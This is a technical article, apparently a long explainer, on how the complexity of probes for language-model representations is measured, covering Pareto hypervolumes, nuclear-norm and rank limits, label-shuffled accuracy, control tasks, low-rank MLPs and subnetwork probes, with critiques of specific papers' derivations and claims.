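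Doubling the vectors moves every point on the frontier to half its former complexity, so the hypervolume up to a bound $C$ becomes what it used to be up to $2C$:

$$\frac{1}{C}\int_0^C a(2c)\,dc = \frac{1}{2C}\int_0^{2C} a(u)\,du$$

In the made-up comparison of representations A and B, B won at a bound of 10 and A won at a bound of 20. If the complexities were nuclear norms, doubling all the vectors in both representations would make A win at a bound of 10, without changing any predictions.

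In practice, representations have no common scale. The random baseline draws each number from a standard normal distribution, so its vectors have a length of about 17 in 300 dimensions and about 28 in 768. The length of BERT's vectors depends on its training.

A researcher could deal with this by dividing each vector by its length. The article on Pareto probing doesn't mention this step, but related code provides some evidence for it. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues introduced Probe-Ably, a framework that automates probing experiments, in *Does My Representation Capture X?*. Probe-Ably's *Source code for probe_ably.core.models.linear* opens with a comment that it is adapted from the linear probe in the Pareto probing repository. The code includes the constants in the nuclear norm, as an extra column, and divides each vector by its Euclidean length before applying $W$. The original experiments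 therefore probably used normalized vectors, although Probe-Ably's developers could have added the step themselves.

If the original code does normalize, doubling the vectors has no effect. The one-hot baseline also loses one possible advantage, because training can no longer lower the norm of $W$ by lengthening the word vectors. But normalization doesn't make all representations comparable. Suppose the vectors of one representation all point in nearly the same direction. They will still differ only slightly after normalization, so a probe will need large weights to tell the words apart. The probe's nuclear norm will be high even if those small differences separate the parts of speech perfectly.

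### The claim about the matrix normal distribution

Pimentel and colleagues connect the nuclear norm to description length, a rival approach that counts the bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe. In one version of that approach, the cost of a probe depends on a prior, a probability distribution over matrices chosen in advance. The less probable a matrix is under the prior, the more bits it takes to describe. They propose the prior

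$$p(W) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert_*^2\right)$$

and state that it is mathematically equivalent to a matrix normal distribution, the extension of the bell curve to matrices. After cancelling $\lambda$ and the other constants, their argument relies on the identity $\lVert W \rVert_*^2 = \mathrm{tr}(W^\top W)$.

This identity is false. The trace of $W^\top W$ is the sum of the squared singular values, which is the square of a different norm, the Frobenius norm. The squared nuclear norm is the square of their sum, which contains additional terms:

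$$\mathrm{tr}(W^\top W) = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 = \lVert W \rVert_F^2 \qquad\quad \lVert W \rVert_*^2 = \Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j$$

For a matrix with singular values 3 and 4, the sum of the squared singular values is 9 + 16 = 25, and the square of their sum is 7² = 49. The two are equal only when the matrix has at most one non-zero singular value.

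The mistake matters because the prior is supposed to favor low-rank matrices. Compare that matrix with one whose only non-zero singular value is 5. Both have a squared Frobenius norm of 25, so the matrix normal distribution makes them equally probable, although the first has rank 2 and the second has rank 1. Their squared nuclear norms are 49 and 25, so the prior that Pimentel and colleagues wrote down favors the rank-1 matrix. With the settings they give, the matrix normal distribution gives each weight an independent bell curve. This corresponds to ordinary weight decay, a common penalty on large weights that does not favor low rank.

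Pimentel and colleagues later published a second version of the article in the ACL Anthology. It adds an appendix on the MLP and describes the parser more clearly, but leaves the identity unchanged.

The experiments don't depend on the mistaken equivalence, because the training objective uses the nuclear norm directly and never the matrix normal distribution. The objective also uses the norm without squaring it, but this makes no difference to which linear probes are optimal. With either penalty, training amounts to minimizing prediction error under some limit on the norm, so varying the penalty's strength produces the same set of optimal probes. The error would only affect someone who relied on the equivalence to measure complexity with a Gaussian prior.

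A deeper problem with any prior, according to Pimentel and colleagues, is that a researcher can always "hack" it to favor particular probes. They also wanted to compare different kinds of probe, and there is no obvious way to compare the nuclear norm of one matrix with the weights of a five-layer MLP. Rank can be extended to a layer inside an MLP, but that takes a separate argument. They therefore added two measures that are not computed from the probe's weights.

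### Complexity as the ability to memorize

The first measure is label-shuffled accuracy. A researcher randomly shuffles the correct labels across all the words in the training set, trains a probe of the same design on the shuffled data, and records its accuracy on that same training set. "Book" might then be labeled a noun in one sentence, a punctuation mark in the next and an adverb in a third. Because no rule connects the words to their labels, the probe can only memorize them or guess the most common label. Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues popularized this kind of test in 2017, when they showed that image classifiers could fit randomly shuffled labels.

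A probe may memorize labels more easily for real sentences than for noise, because real sentences have regular patterns that help tell their words apart. The fully shuffled measure removes these patterns by scrambling the words as well as the labels. BERT then computes its vectors from strings like "a room I bring will", which have the word frequencies of English but not its grammar. The measure only makes sense for contextual representations. A fastText vector doesn't depend on the surrounding words, so scrambling them doesn't change it.

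Scrambling the words made almost no difference on part-of-speech and dependency arc labeling. None of the hypervolumes that Pimentel and colleagues list for contextual representations changed by more than 0.02. But in English dependency parsing, the probes memorized much less when the sentences were scrambled. This suggests that sentence structure helps a probe memorize which word attaches to which, but does little to help it memorize labels.

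Both measures resemble the control tasks that Hewitt and Liang used for selectivity, but the details differ:

| | Control task | Label-shuffled | Fully shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each random label applies to | every occurrence of a word | a single occurrence | a single occurrence |
| Sentences | real | real | scrambled |
| Accuracy measured on | test data | training data | training data |
| Use of the result | subtracted from real accuracy | horizontal axis | horizontal axis |

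In a control task, a word keeps its random label everywhere, so a probe that memorizes the label in training can use it on the test set. Hewitt and Liang intended this because they wanted tasks with a strong structure unrelated to language, rather than no structure.

The consistency is also why a lookup table can solve control tasks without any learned weights. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues give its accuracy as

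$$1 - (\text{share of unseen words}) \times (\text{error rate of guessing the most common label})$$

If 8 percent of the test words are new and guesses for them are wrong 85 percent of the time, the table scores 93.2 percent. A high score on a control task therefore requires access to each word's identity, but not necessarily a large probe. The same table does badly on shuffled labels, because "the" has a different label in almost every sentence. To memorize shuffled labels, the probe must also distinguish between occurrences of "the". The shuffled measures use training accuracy because nothing the probe memorized applies to new sentences.

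### Does success on random labels depend only on the probe?

Control tasks are meant to be learnable only by the probe itself, because a language model cannot have encoded labels that were drawn at random after it was trained. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested whether a probe's score on these tasks therefore depends only on the probe. If so, a probe should do equally well on random labels whichever representation it receives.

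They used the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and a copy of it with all its weights reset to random values. On each they trained a linear probe, an MLP probe, and a method of their own that does without a separate classifier. It trains 200 artificial tokens to place in front of the sentence and has GPT-2 itself produce the label. These are the accuracies in percent on part-of-speech labeling and its control task:

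| Method | Trained GPT-2, real labels | Trained GPT-2, random labels | Reset GPT-2, real labels | Reset GPT-2, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

When only the representation changed, the MLP's score on random labels fell by 24 points and the linear probe's fell by 13. Training GPT-2 evidently made its vectors easier to use even for arbitrary labels, perhaps because a word's identity is easier to recover from them. A control score therefore depends on both the probe and the representation.

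This can make selectivity misleading. On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80 points, compared with 24.43 for the MLP and 40.81 for the linear probe. But judged by accuracy with the reset model, prompting learns the least on its own. It gets only 13.14 percent of the real labels right, barely more than the 12.58 percent from always guessing the most common label.

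Li and colleagues gave each word one random label, so their experiment doesn't directly test the shuffled measures used in Pareto probing. For non-contextual representations, though, the same dependence follows from the definition. Suppose very common words make up 60 percent of a text, the other 40 percent are words that occur only once, and the most common label accounts for 20 percent of all labels. A probe on fastText has to give every occurrence of "the" the same label, so it gets only about 20 percent of the common words right. Even with unlimited capacity, its label-shuffled accuracy can't go much above

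$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.52$$

BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, so the same probe design could in principle reach 1. The same MLP can therefore count as simple on fastText and complex on BERT, which favors fastText when probes are compared at equal complexity. The size of this advantage in practice depends on how close the probes come to these limits.

This measure describes the complexity of a probe together with its input, rather than of the probe alone. That is a reasonable notion of complexity, because a probe that can't tell two occurrences of a word apart can't memorize different labels for them. But it penalizes BERT for distinguishing those occurrences, which is what contextual representations are designed to do.

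### How many labels fit into a probe?

A probe can't memorize more than its parameters can hold. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this limit to bound a probe's accuracy in *Reasoning as State Transition*. They trained probes to read the answers to logic puzzles and math problems from a language model's internal vectors, and wanted to rule out that the probes were solving the problems themselves.

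The proof assumes the hardest possible case, in which each of the $N$ correct answers is yes or no, decided by an independent flip of a fair coin.

1. The answers contain $N$ bits of information, and neither the input nor the language model gives any hint of them.
2. Whatever the trained probe retains about the answers must be in its parameters. If these can hold $P$ bits, its predictions contain at most $P$ bits of information about the answers.
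3. At least $N - P$ bits of uncertainty about the answers therefore remain once we know the predictions, or $1 - P/N$ bits per answer on average.
4. A probe that is right with probability $a$ leaves at most $h_2(a)$ bits per answer, where $h_2(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is the uncertainty of a biased coin. Its expected accuracy must therefore satisfy $h_2(a) \geq 1 - P/N$.

A standard inequality then gives a simpler but slightly looser form:

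$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accuracy}] \leq \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}\cdot\frac{P}{N}}$$

With 20,000 training examples, a probe that can hold 200 bits gets at most 56 percent right, and one that can hold 2,000 bits gets at most 69 percent. At about 14,400 bits, or 0.72 bits per example, the simple form reaches 100 percent and rules out nothing. (The version in step 4 still gives a limit of about 95 percent there.)

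Real probes tend to be far beyond this point if every bit in their parameters counts. Zhang and colleagues don't give a value of $P$ for their probe. For a yes-or-no question about Qwen2.5-7B, the main model they study, the probe's final layer has 7,168 weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is roughly 115,000 bits, or eight times the threshold for 20,000 examples, and the probe also trains other parameters. Training probably can't use all of these bits, so the effective capacity may be much lower, but the bound is only informative if someone can estimate that capacity.

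Even a tight bound would only limit memorization. Real labels follow rules, and some rules take few bits to store. A probe with almost no capacity could learn that words ending in "-ly" are usually adverbs, and would then label thousands of words correctly. So the bound can't show that a small probe is unable to learn a real task by itself. Zhang and colleagues also probed a randomly initialized language model. They report that its accuracy aligns closely with guessing, which is true of their true-or-false tasks, where it scored between 51 and 54 percent. But on two levels of a four-way test of syllogisms, it scored 55 and 57 percent, when guessing gives 25. The test problems were new, so memorized answers can't explain these scores. The trainable parts must have learned something about the task that didn't come from pretraining.

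The bound is more useful for interpreting shuffled labels, where its assumption of random answers is nearly true. Turned around, it gives the least capacity a probe must have. If a probe gets 90 percent of 20,000 shuffled yes-or-no labels right, it must hold at least

$$20{,}000 \times (1 - h_2(0.9)) \approx 10{,}600 \text{ bits}$$

A probe with exactly that capacity could get at most about 63 percent of 200,000 labels right. Memorization accuracy depends on a probe's capacity per training example, so the same design counts as more complex on a smaller treebank.

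This may explain why, in the results of Pimentel and colleagues, BERT's hypervolume for part-of-speech labeling differs more between English and Marathi when complexity is measured by label-shuffled accuracy than by the nuclear norm. The hypervolume is 0.91 in English and 0.80 in Marathi by the nuclear norm, and 0.79 and 0.50 by label-shuffled accuracy. The Marathi treebank is by far the smallest of the five, with a few thousand words, so even a modest MLP can memorize much of it. That moves the whole frontier to the right and leaves less area under it. This problem affects comparisons of hypervolume across languages, but not comparisons of two representations on the same treebank.

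### Model family or trained model, capacity or bias

Pimentel and colleagues call evaluating a probe's complexity "a very open problem", and ask researchers to state exactly what a measure applies to. It may apply to a model family, meaning all the functions that a given design can express, or to a single trained model with particular weights. It may also describe either capacity, meaning which functions the design can represent, or bias, meaning which of these functions training tends to find.

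A cap on rank limits capacity, because a probe with $r = 3$ can't represent any function that needs a fourth direction. A penalty on the nuclear norm only biases training against large matrices, and training can still produce any of them if the data contain enough evidence. Pimentel and colleagues class the shuffled measures and selectivity as estimates of a probe family's capacity under particular training settings.

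Two classical measures from learning theory also describe the capacity of a family of functions. Rademacher complexity is, roughly, how well the best function in the family can fit random labels on real inputs. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is the largest number of freely chosen inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Label-shuffled accuracy is closer to Rademacher complexity, since it also combines real inputs with random labels. But it measures the function that training finds, which may not be the best one in the family, so it reflects the bias of the training procedure as well as the family's capacity. Dropout, for instance, makes memorization harder during training without changing which functions the network can represent.

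The nuclear norm of a linear probe is computed from the same matrix that produces its accuracy. A point on a label-shuffled plot instead combines two separately trained networks, with accuracy taken from the one trained on real labels and complexity from the one trained on shuffled labels. An MLP with a large capacity might learn a nearly linear rule for parts of speech and leave the rest of its capacity unused, but it would still appear at the far right of the plot, just as it would if it had memorized the entire treebank.

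## How does the rank of an MLP probe's layer measure its complexity?

Capping the rank of a linear probe's matrix limits the whole probe, but an MLP has at least two weight matrices, so the rank of one describes only part of the MLP. To restrict an MLP, a researcher can shrink its hidden layer, or keep the layer's size and cap the rank of the matrix that feeds it.

### Shrinking the hidden layer

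Hewitt and Liang shrank the hidden layer. They noted that one could cap the rank alone, but every MLP needs a hidden size anyway, so they expected to learn most from varying that. For part-of-speech labeling they tried 2, 4, 10 and 45 hidden units in place of the default 1,000. Ten units were enough for the real task, and they made memorizing random labels much harder:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Weights | Real accuracy | Control accuracy |
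|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no limit | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 |

The rank-10 linear probe and the 10-unit MLP are almost the same probe. Both compress 1,024 numbers to 10 and expand these into 45 scores, with the same number of weights. The MLP only adds a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, in the middle. That adds 0.2 points on the real task and 16.6 on the control task. The small MLP even memorizes more than the unrestricted linear probe, which has over four times as many weights. So neither the rank nor the number of weights predicts how much a probe can memorize, unless the probes are of the same kind. (Hewitt and Liang are inconsistent about the size of the restricted MLP. The caption of their results gives 10 units,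 but one sentence in the text gives 45, which would mean 48,105 weights and spoil the comparison.)

The limit was less effective on the harder task of finding the word that each word attaches to. When Hewitt and Liang cut an MLP with two hidden layers to 50 units, its control accuracy fell from 92.0 to 89.8, but its accuracy on the real task also fell, from 93.9 to 92.8. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, often failed altogether. With dropout at a rate of 0.4, the MLP with one hidden layer scored 93.4 on random part-of-speech tags, slightly higher than without dropout.

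A probe may also use only part of its hidden layer. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) describes a probe with 64 hidden units that behaved like a network with 10, and a retrained probe with 10 units reached the same accuracy. Hidden size is therefore an upper limit on what a trained probe uses, much like the cap $r$ on a linear probe's rank.

### Capping the rank alone

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, took the option that Hewitt and Liang had passed over. They kept 768 hidden units and limited the rank of the matrix in front of them:

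$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(UV^\top x))$$

Here $x$ is a word's vector from the base version of BERT, and $U$ and $V$ each have 768 rows and $r$ columns. A separate trained layer, the classification head, turns the 768 outputs into label scores. Cao and colleagues set $r$ to 1, 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 125, 250 and 768.

The probe works in four steps:

1. $V^\top$ reduces the word's 768 numbers to $r$ numbers, one for each column of $V$.
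2. $U$ spreads these $r$ numbers over the 768 hidden units.
3. LayerNorm, a standard component of language models, shifts and rescales the 768 values so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.
4. ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

After the first step, the probe's computation depends on the word only through $V^\top x$. If the representations of two words differ only in directions orthogonal to the columns of $V$, the probe gives them the same label. In this sense, $r$ has the same meaning as in a linear probe.

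What the probe can do with the $r$ numbers is different. Suppose $r = 2$, the two numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always 1 or −1, and a label applies when they differ. No linear probe can express this rule, because it would need a weighted sum that is high for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but low for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two ReLU units can:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1) = |z_1 - z_2|$$

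The result is 2 when the numbers differ and 0 when they match. The rule still works with LayerNorm, although the values change. With 768 hidden units, the probe can represent far more complicated boundaries than this one, even though it uses only two directions.

An MLP probe's matrix $UV^\top$ can also have a higher rank, up to 768 compared with a useful maximum of 16 for a linear probe, because it feeds 768 hidden units instead of 17 labels.

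### From rank to bits

To compare this MLP with a different kind of probe, Cao and colleagues counted the bits needed to transmit each probe's parameters to someone who already has BERT. A weight between $a$ and $b$ that must be accurate to within a step of $\epsilon$ takes $\log_2((b-a)/\epsilon)$ bits. For weights between −1 and 1 with steps of 1/128, that is 8 bits each.

The result depends on the precision, so they plotted the MLP twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per weight. $U$ and $V$ together have $2 \times 768 \times r = 1{,}536\,r$ weights, which gives the following totals:

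| Rank $r$ | Bits at 1 per weight | Bits at 32 per weight | Degrees of freedom of $UV^\top$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 49,152 | 1,535 |
| 2 | 3,072 | 98,304 | 3,068 |
| 5 | 7,680 | 245,760 | 7,655 |
| 10 | 15,360 | 491,520 | 15,260 |
| 25 | 38,400 | 1,228,800 | 37,775 |
| 50 | 76,800 | 2,457,600 | 74,300 |
| 125 | 192,000 | 6,144,000 | 176,375 |
| 250 | 384,000 | 12,288,000 | 321,500 |
| 768 | 1,179,648 | 37,748,736 | 589,824 |

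Cao and colleagues deliberately favored the MLP in the 1-bit column by plotting the ordinary probe's accuracy as if each weight took only one bit. They did not train a probe with one-bit weights, which can take only two values.

They report that the MLP's accuracy "falls off heavily" at about 20,000 bits for both part-of-speech labeling and dependency parsing. This must refer to the 1-bit curve, since at 32 bits even rank 1 takes more than twice as many bits. Dividing 20,000 by 1,536 gives a rank of about 13, so the drop lies between the tested ranks of 10 and 25. On the 32-bit curve, the same drop appears at about 640,000 bits.

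A drop at that point is surprising because Hewitt and Liang's probes needed only ten directions to separate 45 tags, and Cao and colleagues had only 17 parts of speech. The two experiments used different language models and treebanks, which may explain the drop, but training is another possible cause. Cao and colleagues trained the MLP with a learning rate of 0.00005, which is normal for adjusting a language model that is already trained but low for new matrices that start from random values. The low-rank probes might have done better with more careful training, in which case part of the drop comes from the training procedure and not from the rank.

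### Why the number of weights overstates the complexity

Many pairs of matrices $U$ and $V$ give the same product. For any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$,

$$(UM)(VM^{-\top})^\top = UMM^{-1}V^\top = UV^\top$$

The probe's predictions depend on $U$ and $V$ only through this product, so the choice of $M$ doesn't affect them. That choice accounts for $r^2$ of the $2dr$ weights, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. This leaves $r(2d - r)$ degrees of freedom, or values that can be chosen independently.

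*Fast and Near-Optimal Matrix Completion via Randomized Basis Pursuit* (2009) reaches the same number from the singular value decomposition. A rank-$r$ matrix has $r$ singular values. Its first left singular vector has $d$ entries but must have length 1, which leaves $d - 1$ free choices. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves $d - 2$, and so on up to the $r$-th. The right singular vectors add the same amount again:

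$$r + 2\sum_{i=1}^{r}(d - i) = r + r(2d - r - 1) = r(2d - r)$$

*Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) uses this count to show how little information a large matrix of low rank holds.

The share of redundant weights is $r/2d$. At rank 10 it is less than 1 percent, so correcting for it barely moves the drop near 20,000 bits. At rank 768 it is half, because $U$ and $V$ together have twice as many weights as the single 768-by-768 matrix they multiply out to, and sending that matrix would be enough to transmit the probe. The raw count therefore stretches the right end of the MLP's curve by up to a factor of two and leaves the left end almost unchanged.

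### What LayerNorm does at low rank

At the left end, there is a different problem. With $r = 1$, $U$ and $V$ are single columns $u$ and $v$, and the probe reads one number, $s = v^\top x$. The hidden units then receive the values $u_j s$. Their mean is $\bar{u}s$, where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the numbers in $u$, and their standard deviation is $\sigma_u |s|$, where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of those numbers. LayerNorm subtracts the first and divides by the second:

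$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(us)_j = \frac{u_j s - \bar{u}s}{\sigma_u |s|} = \mathrm{sign}(s)\,\frac{u_j - \bar{u}}{\sigma_u}$$

The size of $s$ cancels, leaving only its sign. Every word therefore produces one of two fixed vectors, so the head can assign at most two labels. The probe extracts at most one bit about each word, while the entropy of English parts of speech is about 3.61 bits. A rank-1 linear probe with a constant for each label can also use the size of $s$.

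The derivation assumes that nothing is added to $UV^\top x$ before LayerNorm, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. If a constant were added, the output would depend partly on the size of $s$. The output also depends on the size of $s$ when $s$ is very close to zero, because implementations add a tiny number to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The scale and shift that LayerNorm usually learns don't restore the lost information about size, since they turn two fixed vectors into two other fixed vectors.

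LayerNorm loses less information at higher ranks. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes LayerNorm as a centering step followed by a projection onto a sphere. Multiplying all $r$ numbers by the same positive factor gives the same point on the sphere, so the probe can only use their proportions and signs. At rank 2 this leaves a single angle, and at rank 10 it leaves nine numbers instead of ten. LayerNorm can therefore explain poor accuracy at ranks 1 and 2, but probably not the drop between 10 and 25.

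LayerNorm can also make a network more powerful. Ni and colleagues proved that it is non-linear, and that a network of only linear layers and LayerNorm, with three units per layer, can fit any labels on $m$ examples if the number of layers grows in proportion to $m$. The probe has only one LayerNorm, so it gains much less. But the probe's rank doesn't reflect the loss or the gain, and a low-rank MLP without LayerNorm would have a different curve at the same ranks.

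### The subnetwork probe

Cao and colleagues built the low-rank MLP to compare with their own method, the subnetwork probe. This probe deletes parts of BERT until what remains does the task, and it adds no hidden layer. A mask assigns a 0 or a 1 to each weight or block of weights, and a 0 switches off that weight or block.

Gradient descent can't adjust a quantity that is only ever 0 or 1, so in training each mask value $Z$ is a random number between them. It depends on a trainable parameter $\theta$ and on a fresh random draw $u$ between 0 and 1:

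$$S = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta\right)\right) \qquad\quad Z = \min(1, \max(0,\; 1.2\,S - 0.1))$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how sharply $S$ tends toward 0 or 1. The second formula turns any $S$ below about 0.08 into exactly 0 and any $S$ above about 0.92 into exactly 1. The higher $\theta$ is, the more likely the weight is to stay. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty on the share of weights likely to stay. The penalty is zero for the first quarter of training and rises over the next half, so that the probe learns the task before training prunes its weights.

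To vary the complexity, Cao and colleagues let one mask value control more or fewer weights. They count 72 weight matrices in BERT, six in each of its 12 layers. At the coarsest setting each matrix stays or goes as a whole, so the mask takes 72 bits. With one value per neuron, the setting they used for their main results, they would need 55,296 bits if every matrix were 768 by 768, as they state. (In BERT's standard design, two of the six are four times that size, so the finer masks cost more than their count implies.)

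They found that subnetwork probing Pareto-dominates MLP probing, because the subnetwork probe was more accurate at every level of complexity, even with the MLP at 1 bit per weight. The subnetwork probe had high accuracy on part-of-speech labeling and dependency parsing with only 72 bits.

### Does the subnetwork probe really dominate?

The bit count leaves out the classification head. Both probes have one, and Cao and colleagues trained it by gradient descent along with the rest of the probe. The documentation of NeuroSurgeon, a software package that reimplements the method, also describes the method as optimizing a binary mask and a linear probe at the same time.

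For part-of-speech labeling, the head is a linear layer from 768 numbers to 17 labels, with 13,056 weights and 17 constants. Counting those weights at 1 bit each raises the subnetwork probe's complexity from 72 bits to about 13,100. It raises the MLP probe's complexity, at the point where its accuracy drops, from 20,000 bits to about 33,100. The subnetwork probe is then smaller than the MLP probe by a factor of 2.5 instead of nearly 280.

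This does not reverse the result, because the head adds the same amount to both probes, and a curve that is above another everywhere stays above it when both shift right equally. But it shows that the MLP is a weak baseline at low complexity. The head alone, applied directly to BERT's vectors, is an ordinary linear probe that counts as zero bits on this scale and can read all 768 directions. A rank-1 MLP counts as 1,536 bits and passes the same head only one bit of information per word. The simplest MLPs are therefore less capable than a zero-bit probe, so beating them with 72 bits shows little. The accuracy of the head alone would be a more useful baseline, because it would show how much the 72 choices add, but Cao and colleagues compare the subnetwork probe only with MLPs and with fine-tuning, where all of BERT's weights can change.

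Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, later adapted the method to find which parts of a model produce a given behavior. They removed the linear probe and trained the mask so that the masked model reproduces the full model's output. Training then adds only the mask, so the mask's bits account for all the added complexity. This works only because they study what the model already outputs. BERT doesn't output parts of speech, so predicting them still requires a probe.

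Cao and colleagues also claim that their probe is worse at learning a task by itself. To test this, they ran both probes on BERT with its encoder reset to random weights but its word embeddings intact, and on BERT with everything reset. Besides part-of-speech labeling and dependency parsing, they included named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organizations. In each cell, the subnetwork probe comes first and the full-rank MLP second:

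| Task | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech labeling | 93.39 / 90.25 | 87.53 / 86.53 | 71.53 / 69.16 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.86 / 76.65 | 54.31 / 54.09 | 39.84 / 42.81 |
| Named entity recognition | 87.94 / 84.80 | 68.09 / 69.35 | 30.83 / 53.25 |

The figures support the abstract's unqualified claim of "lower accuracy on random models" in only three of the six comparisons. On part-of-speech labeling, the subnetwork probe scores higher than the MLP on both reset models. On parsing, the two are practically tied when only the encoder is reset. The only large difference is in named entity recognition with everything reset, where the MLP scores 22 points higher.

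The claim holds for part-of-speech labeling when the penalty on the mask is stronger. With the maximum penalty at 25 instead of 1, the subnetwork probe scores 90.66 on trained BERT, above the MLP, and 86.23 and 68.65 on the reset models, below the MLP. But the same setting reduces the named entity recognition score on trained BERT to 72.26, far below the MLP's. For parsing, none of the four settings tested satisfies both halves of the claim.

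The gap between trained and reset BERT is larger for the subnetwork probe in all six comparisons. For parsing with the encoder reset, for example, it is 32.6 points against 22.6. That 10-point difference comes almost entirely from the subnetwork probe's higher accuracy on trained BERT, rather than from a reduced ability to learn the task on its own.

The subnetwork probe also measures something different from what the MLP probe measures. The MLP reads the vectors that BERT actually computes, while the mask changes BERT, which produces new vectors. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that part of their probe's strength comes from using the entire model. Using the entire model also lets them see which layers the surviving weights are in. In trained BERT, the weights for parts of speech are in lower layers than those for parsing, and those for named entities are higher still, while in the reset encoder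 the surviving weights are spread evenly. But the method is unsuitable for comparing BERT with fastText, because fastText has no layers to prune.

### Rank limits in 2026

Researchers still restrict probes by rank, although they don't all count it in the same way. *WAQS* (2026) uses a quadratic probe, which computes a score $x^\top W x$ from products of pairs of numbers in the vector. For Llama-3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a full matrix $W$ would have 16.8 million entries. The paper therefore sets $W = \frac{1}{2}(UV^\top + VU^\top)$, where $U$ and $V$ have 4, 8 or 16 columns. With 8 columns, that leaves 65,536 weights. The score then simplifies to

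$$x^\top W x = \sum_{i=1}^{R} (u_i^\top x)(v_i^\top x)$$

where $R$ is the number of columns. Each term multiplies two different projections of $x$, so the probe reads up to $2R$ directions, and $W$ can have a rank of $2R$. A probe with a nominal rank of 8 may therefore read 16 directions, twice as many as the rank-8 MLP of Cao and colleagues would.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, restrict a linear probe's direction rather than its rank. Each probe detects one concept with a single direction, so its matrix already has rank 1. They require this direction to lie in a subspace of 8 to 128 dimensions, chosen because changes within it have the largest effect on the model's output. This restriction lowered the median detection accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 percent.

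In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) plot accuracy against the number of parameters, much as Cao and colleagues did. They study OthelloGPT, a small model trained on transcripts of Othello games. Ordinary linear probes classify each of the 64 squares as empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent with 99 percent accuracy, using a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations of square and state. The new probe instead learns one vector for each square and one for each state, then combines them. It also reaches about 99 percent accuracy, with 56,582 parameters compared with the linear probes' 98,304.

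To check whether low rank alone explained why the new probe needed fewer parameters, Lee and colleagues kept only the $k$ largest singular values of the ordinary probes' matrix. At $k = 80$, with about as many parameters as the new probe, accuracy was 85 percent. Reaching 99 percent required $k = 120$ and about 1.5 times as many parameters as the new probe. They concluded that their probe had found structure beyond low rank.

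Both counts include redundant parameters. Subtracting these, as for $UV^\top$, leaves the rank-120 matrix with 70,080 degrees of freedom and the new probe with about 53,900, so the ratio falls from 150 to 130 percent. The truncated matrices may also understate the accuracy possible with low rank alone, because truncating a trained matrix keeps the directions with the largest weights, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most for accuracy. The new probe passes the model's vector through a 52-by-2 matrix and is linear in that vector, so it is equivalent to a linear probe of rank 104 at most. A linear probe trained with a rank limit of 104 could therefore reach the same accuracy.

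## Why do part-of-speech and arc labeling fail to separate representations?

BERT computes a word's vector from the whole sentence and fastText from the word alone, so BERT should score well above fastText on a good test of grammatical knowledge. But on the two labeling tasks that Pimentel and colleagues tried first, BERT's hypervolumes were usually within a few hundredths of fastText's, and some were lower. They blame the tasks, which they call "toyish", because a word's identity predicts its label so well that context can add little. This is a good explanation for part-of-speech labeling but a weaker one for arc labeling. Some of the rankings also change with the complexity measure.

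### The experiments

Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT, fastText, one-hot vectors and random vectors in all five languages. They tested ALBERT and RoBERTa only in English, because those models were trained only on English text. The BERT model was multilingual BERT, a single model for about a hundred languages.

The researchers trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs for each combination of language, representation and task. They drew the number of hidden layers uniformly from zero to five, so about one in six MLPs had no hidden layers and was a linear probe. They drew the hidden size from between 32 and 1,024 units on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the draws fall below 181 units. Each further layer has half as many units as the one before, so a five-layer MLP that starts with 32 units ends with 2, and everything it uses about a word has to pass through those two numbers.

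These are the resulting hypervolumes, with BERT first and fastText second:

| Task and complexity measure | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, nuclear norm | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Part of speech, rank | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Part of speech, label-shuffled | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
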